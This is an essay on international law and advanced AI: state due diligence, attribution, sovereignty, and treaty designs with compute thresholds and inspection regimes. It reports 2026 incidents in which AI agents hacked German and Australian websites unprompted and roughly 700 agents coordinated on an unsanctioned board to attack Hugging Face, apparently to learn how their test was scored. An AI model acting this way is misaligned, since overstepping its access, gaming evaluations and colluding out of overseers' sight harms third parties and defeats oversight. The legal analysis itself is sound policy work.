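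The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1949 that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, and that Albania should have warned the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid them itself. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The first condition is less certain than it looks, because the word "knowingly" has no equivalent in the judgment's French text, as Ridings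 (2024) notes in *La diligence due en droit international*.

Each of those disputes involved one source and one injured neighbour. Climate change has millions of sources, and nobody can trace a particular flood to one country's emissions. The International Court of Justice nevertheless applied a duty of prevention to climate change in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The judges held that every state must use all means reasonably available to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including harm that builds up from many countries' emissions. A state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding on governments, but it gives the Court's considered view of their binding obligations.

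Supporters of a similar duty for AI can cite the opinion against a government that says its companies are only a few among many. But they still have to identify the obligation that a careless state would breach. According to Verfassungsblog, a German legal blog, the Court treated due diligence as the standard for judging how a state carries out another obligation, not as an obligation itself. In the climate case, that other obligation was to protect the environment, and an AI system that breaks into a bank does not damage the environment. Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's work on the subject, has asked whether the Court left room for a general duty not to harm other states. For now, *Corfu Channel* is the better precedent for AI because it covers other states' rights of every kind.

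*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law also applies, because the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI, including where the harm would occur abroad. It relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible when activities on their territory seriously harm people in other countries. But this reasoning hardly applies to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States accepts the main UN treaty on civil and political rights only for people on its own territory, and China has signed but not ratified it. The European Court of Human Rights also refused in 2024 to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other governments over their emissions.

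### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, lawyers had to use invented examples to discuss cross-border harm from AI. In the spring of 2026, a group of AI agents, systems that use software to carry out tasks on their own, took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The group belonged to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and the public learned of this only in September. Later that month, the press reported that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without being told to. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists both cases, along with several break-ins by Anthropic's models.

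The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI was scoring the agents' test. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this may have been a largely American affair, whereas the German and Australian cases clearly crossed a border.

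### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, such as its army or intelligence service, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual 2.0, writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) that autonomy does not make it legally harder to attribute an operation to a state. In his example, a military unit uses an autonomous cyber tool, and the operation is attributed to the unit's state even if nobody in the unit could have predicted the result.

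The test for control is strict. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had armed, trained and funded the contras, but the International Court of Justice did not treat their abuses as American acts because it had no proof that the United States had directed those particular operations. A government that gives an AI company contracts, cheap land and electricity has far less control over the company than the United States had over the contras. The same test applies to Chinese developers, and state ownership alone would not make a company's acts the state's. Nothing public suggests that American officials directed the German or Australian break-ins, so neither was an act of the United States.

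Private conduct can still make a state responsible. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act. Iran was responsible at that stage for failing to stop the attack, because its authorities knew about it and had the means to end it. Once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation, the militants' conduct became Iran's own. An American government that publicly approved of an AI break-in and chose to let it continue would likewise risk making the break-in an act of the United States. Otherwise, Germany or Australia could complain only that the United States had failed to take reasonable care.

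### Can an accident violate sovereignty?

Van Benthem considers a case in which a government uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model attacks a system in another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The attack counts as an act of the state, though nobody in the government intended it. She assumes that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, which Britain denies, and asks whether breaching it requires intent or some other state of mind.

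The Tallinn Manual describes two kinds of sovereignty violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over the functions of its government. According to Schmitt, neither requires intent, so a state violates sovereignty if its spying tool unexpectedly damages the foreign computers it was meant to map. Unlawful intervention does require intent, because it involves coercion, which means trying to take away another state's choice.

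Some lawyers would excuse a state that made an honest and reasonable mistake, as human rights law and the law of war sometimes do. Schmitt thinks the excuse should fail here because it would leave the victim to bear the harm from someone else's error. In his view, the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make that state bear the risk. This argument applies especially well to autonomous systems, since a government could otherwise reduce its responsibility by supervising them less.

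If an American agency's agent had hacked the Australian website, the unauthorised access alone would be a violation under France's strict view. For most Western governments, it would depend on what the agent did there. Disabling a page for filing tax returns would probably interfere with a government function, while copying a list of park opening hours would not. Van Benthem adds that a state's decision to classify AI infrastructure as critical or essential may affect how these rules apply. Britain, for example, classified data centres as critical in 2024.

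### What a state must foresee, know and be able to do

For private developers, the claim has to rest on prevention, and each of its conditions raises a difficulty.

The risk must be foreseeable. Early in 2026, an American official could reasonably have said that few people expected AI agents to take over a stranger's website. That claim became much weaker after July, when OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

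The harm must also be severe enough, though lawyers disagree on the threshold. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm require "significant" harm, which their commentary explains as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The Tallinn Manual requires serious adverse consequences for the other state. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers would meet both standards, but a hijacked website probably would not meet either unless people depended on it.

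Knowledge is the hardest condition to apply. Under a 2021 report by UN experts, which UNIDIR cites, a state must be aware of the wrongful activity or have "been notified in good faith", but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. If OpenAI kept the German incident to itself until September, American officials may have known nothing about it. But a rule that required actual knowledge would give governments a reason not to ask. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, recalls that the law has long expected the vigilance of a good government. He suggests that better technology raises the standard of what a state ought to know, and wants the Commission to examine this question more thoroughly. A government that hosts the world's leading AI companies can hardly claim that it was unable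 to find out.

Finally, the state must be able to act. The United States clearly can, since one letter from its Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw a model in June. A state's capacity is less obvious when a company in one country trains its models in another. Autonomous ships raise a similar problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) describes Cedric Pfeiler's argument that the country where such a ship is registered cannot supervise it without data that may be stored on foreign servers. A contract with the shipowner does not override European or Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad, so Pfeiler concludes that the governments need an agreement. If an American company trained a model in the Emirates, the American government could question the company's engineers, but only the Emirati authorities could enter the data centre without anyone's permission.

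A German claim against the United States would probably fail because the published facts show neither American knowledge nor serious harm. An Australian claim would depend on how much damage the agent did, whether the hack came after the July warning, and what American officials had done in the meantime. A third or fourth incident of the same kind would be much harder to excuse.

### Why many governments would resist this argument

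Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely one is. In the climate opinion, the judges could rely on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Nothing comparable exists for the chance that people lose control of an AI system. A government may reasonably refuse to restrict an industry over a risk that nobody can calculate.

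Part of the reply comes from the 2001 articles, which define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against irreversible damage. But the United States has long denied that this principle is binding law, and even a claim of low probability needs some evidence, or states would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. The legal argument about human extinction is therefore plausible but unproven. The disagreement hardly matters for break-ins by AI agents, because these have already happened.

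Critics also point out, correctly, that due diligence requires effort, not success. A state that did its reasonable best has met its obligation even if the harm occurs, and nothing in the cases makes a dangerous activity unlawful in itself. The Trail smelter, for example, kept operating. But a government can't decide for itself whether it did enough. As a Columbia Law School blog explains, the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea both require an objective assessment, which considers factors such as the available science, international standards and the size of the risk. A state that had considered the danger and decided to do nothing would have a weak defence. If no safeguard could make a particular experiment reasonably safe, due care might even require the government to stop it, but that would not amount to a general ban on training large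 models.

No court has yet applied any of this to AI training. Ridings's proposal to the International Law Commission names AI development as a field where due diligence is relevant, but by 2026 the Commission had received only a first report on the topic, with no draft text. Oyarzábal warns that most of the detailed practice comes from environmental and climate law, and that some of it may not transfer to other fields without distortion. The Commission confined its earlier work on cross-border harm to the physical environment. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also records that European and Chinese views differ on applying *Corfu Channel* to cyberspace. Supporters can answer that judges had never applied the rule to mines before 1949, or to greenhouse gases until very recently. But when judges applied it to greenhouse gases, they had a large body of environmental treaties and declarations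 to work with, and a court asked about AI today would have far less.

The objection with the most historical precedent is that a broad duty would let strong states supervise weak ones. Some governments already claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. If they applied that doctrine to AI, governments with few engineers would be the most likely to be judged unable. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, examines this possibility and finds that the least developed countries would be hurt most.

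In *Corfu Channel*, Britain sent its navy to sweep the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions, to collect the mines as evidence. The Court held that Albania had failed in its duty, but also that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. It rejected the right of intervention that Britain claimed, remarking that such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". A state's breach of the duty therefore does not entitle other states to enter its territory. What they may do in response is a separate question.

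The due diligence required of a state also depends on its means. At present the duty would be most demanding for the United States and China, which have most of the advanced developers and the officials to oversee them. This is fair to poorer countries, but a developer could avoid supervision by moving to a country with little capacity to provide it. Oyarzábal sees international cooperation as a way to help states meet duties beyond their own capacity. Such help would be more useful to a small country than reminders of its obligations, and easier to reconcile with its sovereignty.

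### What the duty supports now

The clearest obligation is to warn. Albania's main failure was not warning the ships as they approached. If American officials learn that an AI agent has got into German systems and could do serious damage there, they should tell the German government immediately. If Germany reports an intrusion first, the United States should investigate and take feasible steps to stop it.

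The duty also supports ordinary safeguards in national law. A government could require developers to keep tests of hacking ability off the open internet, record what their agents do, and report escapes quickly. Some of these precautions are basic, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. International law lets each state choose its methods. A lawsuit by California counts towards America's efforts as much as a federal rule would, because a country's regional governments are part of the state.

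The 2001 articles go further for hazardous activities with physical effects abroad. A government should assess the risk before it authorises such an activity, notify the states likely to suffer, and normally wait up to six months for their reply. Those states can ask for consultations but have no veto, and the government may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security. This would be a sensible model for AI, and it shows that a state can give prior notice without handing control to foreign governments. States are not yet obliged to follow it for AI, because the articles never became a treaty and do not cover harm that travels only as data. The articles were also written with cases like a factory near a border in mind, where only a few states are at risk, whereas an advanced AI model might harm every state.

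Due diligence sets no specific limit on training compute and gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a data centre. Rules that exact need a treaty. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal work on regulating AI.

Compensation needs a treaty too. Without one, a victim state would have to show under general international law that the other state's failure caused the damage. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected who should pay for it afterwards, particularly across borders. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes showing that the harm would not have occurred "but for" the conduct from showing that the link was direct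 and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Both are difficult when the failure is weak regulation and an AI agent chose the target. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded Bosnia no money because nobody had proved that Serbian efforts would have succeeded.

Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground in other countries, even if the state took every precaution and a private company owned the object. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars under that treaty and general international law, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. No state has accepted comparable liability for damage caused by an AI system.

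## What would enforceable rules on advanced AI require a state to accept?

An enforceable rule needs a binding obligation, verification (through inspection, records or technical means) and consequences for a breach. Due diligence supplies only the obligation, so governments would need a treaty to add verification and consequences. Its drafters would have to settle which AI it covers, what triggers its rules, who checks compliance, what happens to a violator and how a member can leave.

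Most proposals use training compute as at least part of the trigger, because developers can calculate it before a run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act also uses compute, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models above 10^26. The treaty proposals differ mostly in what a state must accept once a run exceeds the threshold.

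### A narrow binding core

Stauffacher would write binding rules only against people losing control of the most advanced systems and against the misuse of such systems for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to models that exceed a threshold set between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and each would keep full control of deployment, content, data and industrial policy.

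The design copies banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra standards, including higher capital requirements, for the few banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and left the other banks to national supervisors. This precedent supports the design's narrow scope better than its binding force, because the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has no legal authority over any country. Its members apply the standards through their own laws.

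Stauffacher does not specify an inspector, penalties or an exit clause, but proposes that the UN's scientific panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Even that would be a large change, because the panel currently may not prescribe policy. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring many more companies under binding rules, and a government whose companies were affected would be unlikely to see the decision as scientific advice rather than policy.

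Inspectors could not use the capability condition to stop a dangerous training run before it began, because developers can demonstrate a capability only after training. If a model must meet both conditions to be covered, an equally capable model trained more efficiently would escape regulation. A company that reproduces a rival's dangerous model a year later has not gone beyond the state of the art, so on a literal reading its copy would also be unregulated.

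### An audited process

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. A state that accepted such a rule would keep its AI industry and its models, but independent auditors would judge whether its companies had followed the agreed steps. Currently, only national regulators make that judgement, if anyone does.

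Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If so, a renewed race is itself the penalty for cheating, because a government that cheats can expect its rival to stop holding back. Each state would also have little reason to abandon restraint as long as the other maintains it.

Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government expects from racing. If it thinks the winner will gain a decisive and safe advantage, it does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. If it thinks the race could end in disaster for the winner as well, it does best by holding back, provided it can see its rival doing the same. So the argument depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing about the danger and on verification being good enough, both of which are still in dispute.

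### A US-China treaty that others join

A treaty between the United States and China would cover most advanced AI development even if no other country signed at first. An article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, proposes a conditional version, which would restrict development only when models come close to being able to cause global threats. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China's, would decide whether a model is safe. Governments would make developers cooperate by controlling their access to computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and also recommends a conditional treaty.

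A government that signs a conditional treaty gives up little at first, but it must accept that, perhaps years later, it won't have the final say on whether its own best model is too dangerous to develop further. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The U.S. and Chinese governments would have to agree on the warning signs in advance, because neither is likely to accept a new one that applies to its own latest model.

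China might have practical difficulty too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and security bodies with a stake in AI risk but finds none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models. Chinese officials would have to rely on American findings if only the American side could test models with authority. Asia Society expects the talks to produce several overlapping arrangements over a year or two, not a single treaty.

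A bilateral treaty is also easy to end, because one party's departure is enough. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

Countries that later joined an AI treaty between the two leading powers would be accepting rules they had not written, which is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began similarly, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other governments then used the superpowers' need for their signatures to strengthen the promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. Governments outside an AI treaty would have less bargaining power, because the two leaders' agreement would already cover most of the world's advanced developers.

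### A ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide limit on training compute and negotiations on an agency to enforce it. Miotti now heads the campaign group ControlAI, and argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

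The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would also start with the United States and China, with nearly all other countries expected to join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the fifteen articles, the agreement would forbid any training above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report its code, data and expected compute to a new technical body, and would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The body could pause a run it found alarming. Further training of a finished model could not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

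These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. The annotated draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls its numbers guesses and suggests that they might not belong in the treaty. States could settle them separately, as they settled the details of nuclear safeguards with the IAEA, and each government would then have a second chance to bargain.

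MIRI's draft would also require members to control or ban research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including some purely theoretical work. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers who report to the international body. At present, a Chinese or American engineer who told foreign officials about a secret government project would risk prison.

The penalties start with closer monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of hardware, and extend to force as a last resort. A member may leave on twelve months' notice. During those months, the other members may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and it must cooperate. This makes leaving much more restricted than under the nuclear treaty, where a departing state can at least keep its trained physicists and the plants it built itself.

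The United States and China would be in a stronger position than other states. They would be the first, and perhaps the only, members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Because the Council approves challenge inspections, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI cites as its model, was written to prevent this. As safeguards, MIRI proposes that the two countries also monitor each other with their own intelligence services and that members promise not to obstruct verification. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites.

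MIRI doesn't expect governments to begin here. It suggests they first promise jointly not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would rather start with domestic law, which doesn't need other countries' consent. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American methods.

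### Five levels of checking

All four designs depend on what outsiders can find out. The possible checks range from reading a government's own report to examining the model itself. With each step, inspectors learn more and the state must give up more secrecy.

The mildest requirement is a declaration, in which a government reports its large data centres and the training runs it knows of. This reveals the size and timing of its national effort. Such reports need no new technology, and the EU already requires companies to tell the European Commission about models above its threshold. Declarations alone catch few governments that lie, but they give inspectors claims to check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the United States and China all have some form of self-reporting for developers and that this does not replace external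 checks. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes adding reports on how data centres are used and having an international agency monitor national regulators. A regulator that wanted to please its government could still omit some details.

A chip registry tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. It can show that someone is assembling a large cluster, or that chips have gone missing. Registering new chips is practical because few companies design and make them. Chips already sold are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, so a complete registry would need inspectors in Chinese factories. It would also disclose how much computing power each country's armed forces have bought,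 unless governments exempted military chips, but states could easily use that exemption to hide other chips. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's advisers think tracking compute is a feasible place to start.

Monitoring power and networks shows whether chips are busy and, to some extent, what they are doing. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. A chatbot service has more traffic with the outside world, and its load rises and falls with its users' daily activity. Satellites can spot a large data centre's cooling equipment without anyone's permission, but meters and network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, have to be installed inside. They would reveal when a company trains its models and how much business it does. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists power and network monitoring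 among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. The devices exist, but a state would have to trust that a rival had not tampered with them or used them to monitor more than it should.

Inspectors in the building could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, and look for cables that the plans don't show. Governments have decades of experience with such visits in other fields, and they could use managed access to cover what inspectors don't need to see. The inspectors would still learn the layout and probably some of the security arrangements. To keep the number of sites manageable, MIRI's proposal would require members to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. That would include the machines of many university laboratories.

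Inspectors can learn what a training run produced only from its records and the model's weights. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so an inspector could pick one interval at random and have the developer repeat that stretch of training on a machine both sides trust. A matching result is good evidence that the training log is genuine. Testers with access to the finished model could then look for dangerous abilities. But the records and weights also contain nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. MIRI's proposal would let the technical body's staff read them only under supervision, at the developer's own secure site.

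In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong points to cryptography as another possibility. It can already prove to an outsider that a computation took place without revealing a model's weights or data. But producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the work it certifies, which is tolerable for one answer from a model and a serious obstacle for months of training.

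Recent assessments of these methods are cautiously positive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford University group, found that some agreements could be verified with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions. Others would need major investment, and checks on AI in data centres appeared possible within a few years, given a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by American, Chinese and European researchers, judged that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Nobody has yet tried a full system on a rival's data centre.

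### What an inspector could see

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. On 10,000 chips it would take about 289 days.

The larger cluster is hard to hide. At MIRI's price, the chips alone cost about $3 billion. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts, roughly what 120,000 American homes use. The power company, the chip supplier and anyone with satellite pictures would know about it. The smaller cluster draws 15 megawatts, like an ordinary commercial data centre, and costs about $300 million. It would attract less notice, but the developer would have to keep it secret for more than nine months, while engineers came and went and inspectors might visit at any time.

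An inspector with no access to the model can still use the number of chips, their speed and the days they ran to calculate the most training that could have taken place. This calculation does not show whether the developer trained one model with 10^26 FLOP or five with 2 × 10^25 each, since both would produce similar power readings. If the treaty limits single runs, the inspector also has to ask for the training records.

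The time available to inspectors depends heavily on where the threshold is. At the same speed per chip, the runs would take:

| Training compute | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 495 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A monthly visit would have a good chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, the owner of a large data centre could break the treaty within a day, so visits would be useless without instruments that monitor the chips continuously. The table also shows why MIRI chose 16 chips as the largest unmonitored cluster, since a cluster of that size would need five years to reach that limit.

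### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The 10,000-chip cluster could then train it in 36 days instead of 289, and a treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 would not cover it.

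Developers can also improve a model after its main training, such as by rewarding it for correct answers or teaching it to imitate a stronger model. MIRI proposes a separate, lower limit on this further training. Stauffacher accepts that fixed numbers become a weaker guide to capability and wants regular reviews. MIRI would let its technical body revise the threshold, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, and let the body's director-general make emergency changes for up to thirty days. A country outside the Council would therefore have to accept a limit that others could tighten without its vote.

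Treaties have dealt with changing limits before. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, in which a proposal passes if no member objects within a set time. This protects each state's consent, but a single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the members. The lists have rarely changed, whereas an AI threshold might need to change every year.

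### Does a narrow core leave every country free?

Stauffacher argues that no country's development path is "meaningfully constrained" by an agreement to avoid outcomes that would endanger every path. This is hard to dispute if only the outcomes are considered, since Kenya's plans for farming or health don't depend on anyone losing control of an AI system. But to prevent such an accident, a treaty has to regulate the activities that might lead to it, and a very large training run may also produce a better model for designing medicines.

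The claim fits the proposed threshold fairly well. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Several wealthy states could afford that, but most national programmes plan nothing that big. The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss open model that Stauffacher recommends as a public good, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the lower end of Stauffacher's range.

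MIRI's treaty would have forbidden Apertus, which used six times the permitted compute. Even a training run at the treaty's limit would cost only about $1.4 million in chip rental. Countries could keep using existing models for farming, medicine or teaching, and the technical body could authorise some specialised training. But a government that wanted to train its own successor to Apertus would have to abandon the plan, perhaps for decades. MIRI can reply that survival requires this, but the treaty would not leave countries free to choose their own paths in AI.

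A narrow core may also widen over time. If reviewers halved the 10^26 compute line every eight months to keep pace with improvements in algorithms, it would reach the size of the Apertus training run in 32 months. Stauffacher's capability condition would still keep ordinary national models outside the rules. The loopholes in that condition are partly a trade-off for this protection.

### Do thresholds favour the leaders?

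Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Some American proposals seem to invite that objection. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants "some constraints" on China's AI development but "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

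If companies may cross the line once they pass tests and audits, the rule favours those that already have safety staff, lawyers and experience with large models. Most of these are American. A newcomer in India or Brazil would have to build all of that before its first serious attempt. Under Stauffacher's principle that obligations should follow what a system can do, regardless of who built it, the newcomer would face the same requirements as the established companies but find them harder to meet.

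An absolute cap, by contrast, requires the leader to stop while everyone else may catch up to the cap. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The leader would still have its existing models, which may be well above the cap, and engineers who remember how they built them. A fair cap would therefore need terms for using those older models. These might include access for other members, which is one reason to treat access as part of the bargain.

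Salib argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling, meaning restrictions that hold a rival back, to encourage a mutual deal. A treaty signed under such pressure would still be valid, as long as nobody threatened force. But the Chinese government would probably regard the threat as interference, and a party that signed because of it would have little interest in helping the inspectors.

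### Inspection as espionage

Governments have reason to suspect inspectors, as Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows, and Scher and colleagues concede that their own scheme risks leaking sensitive information. AI makes this problem worse because a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, whereas an inspector who sees a secret aircraft can't take it away. Some of a company's most valuable secrets are also ideas short enough for an inspector to remember.

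A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Stauffacher describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, which were made because the centres' computing power was supporting one side's military operations. Banking and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. An enemy could probably find data centres without a register, but precise information about their chips, power supplies and cooling would make attacks easier. Governments would therefore be right to insist on strict rules about who can see the register.

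Narrow questions are the best protection for confidential information. Amodo recommends that the parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders may check, while weights, training data and customer data stay hidden. For example, a monitor might report only whether the chips in a hall did more than a certain amount of training that month. The UN's advisers suggest data centres that both sides run together, so that neither has to rely on the other's machines. Before such a centre ran a test, the two sides could also verify that its chips' memory had been overwritten, which would leave no room for a hidden program.

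Inspectors can best keep their questions narrow when a rule limits quantity. They can count chips and hours without learning how the model works, much as a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without learning how the plant enriches it. As algorithms improve, counting gradually becomes less adequate. Once a small training run can produce a dangerous model, inspectors have to know which methods the developer used and what the model can do, and both are secrets. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, already considers it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A government that delays inspection to protect its companies may therefore face more intrusive inspection later. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and neither country would have to open a data centre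 to begin that work.

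## What may be done about a state that refuses the rules?

A state can refuse a rule on advanced AI by breaking a treaty it has joined or by never joining. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs. A member that permits a run above the cap has broken a promise, and the other members can demand that it stop, but a state that never joined has promised nothing. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980) provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing.

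Non-interference gives the most protection to a state that refuses the rules. The Nicaragua judgment leaves foreign policy to each state, and whether to sign a treaty is a foreign policy choice. The state can therefore object both to the rules and to pressure to accept them. Coercive pressure may be unlawful intervention, and if it includes an unlawful threat of force, the resulting signature is void.

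An agreement among 190 states would not bind a state that refused to join it. A rule that nearly all states follow can eventually become customary international law, but a state that objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming is generally exempt. The United States and China would both know to object. The duty of due diligence already binds them, but it does not cap AI training.

### Retorsion and the denial of chips

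Retorsion doesn't require a breach, so governments can use it against both members and outsiders. They can refuse visas to a state's AI researchers, end joint projects, expel diplomats or stop aid, as long as they have not promised otherwise. These steps are legally safe but usually weak. A government that thinks AI will decide its future is unlikely to abandon a training run to restore diplomatic relations.

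The members of a treaty could also agree not to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to non-members, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention withhold certain chemicals. A non-member that belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) could challenge the ban, and the treaty's members would have to rely on the WTO's security exception. The ban would hurt a country that imports all its chips more than it would hurt China.

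Almost no state could use this penalty against the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan are best placed to cut off its supply, but both depend on American military protection.

### Countermeasures

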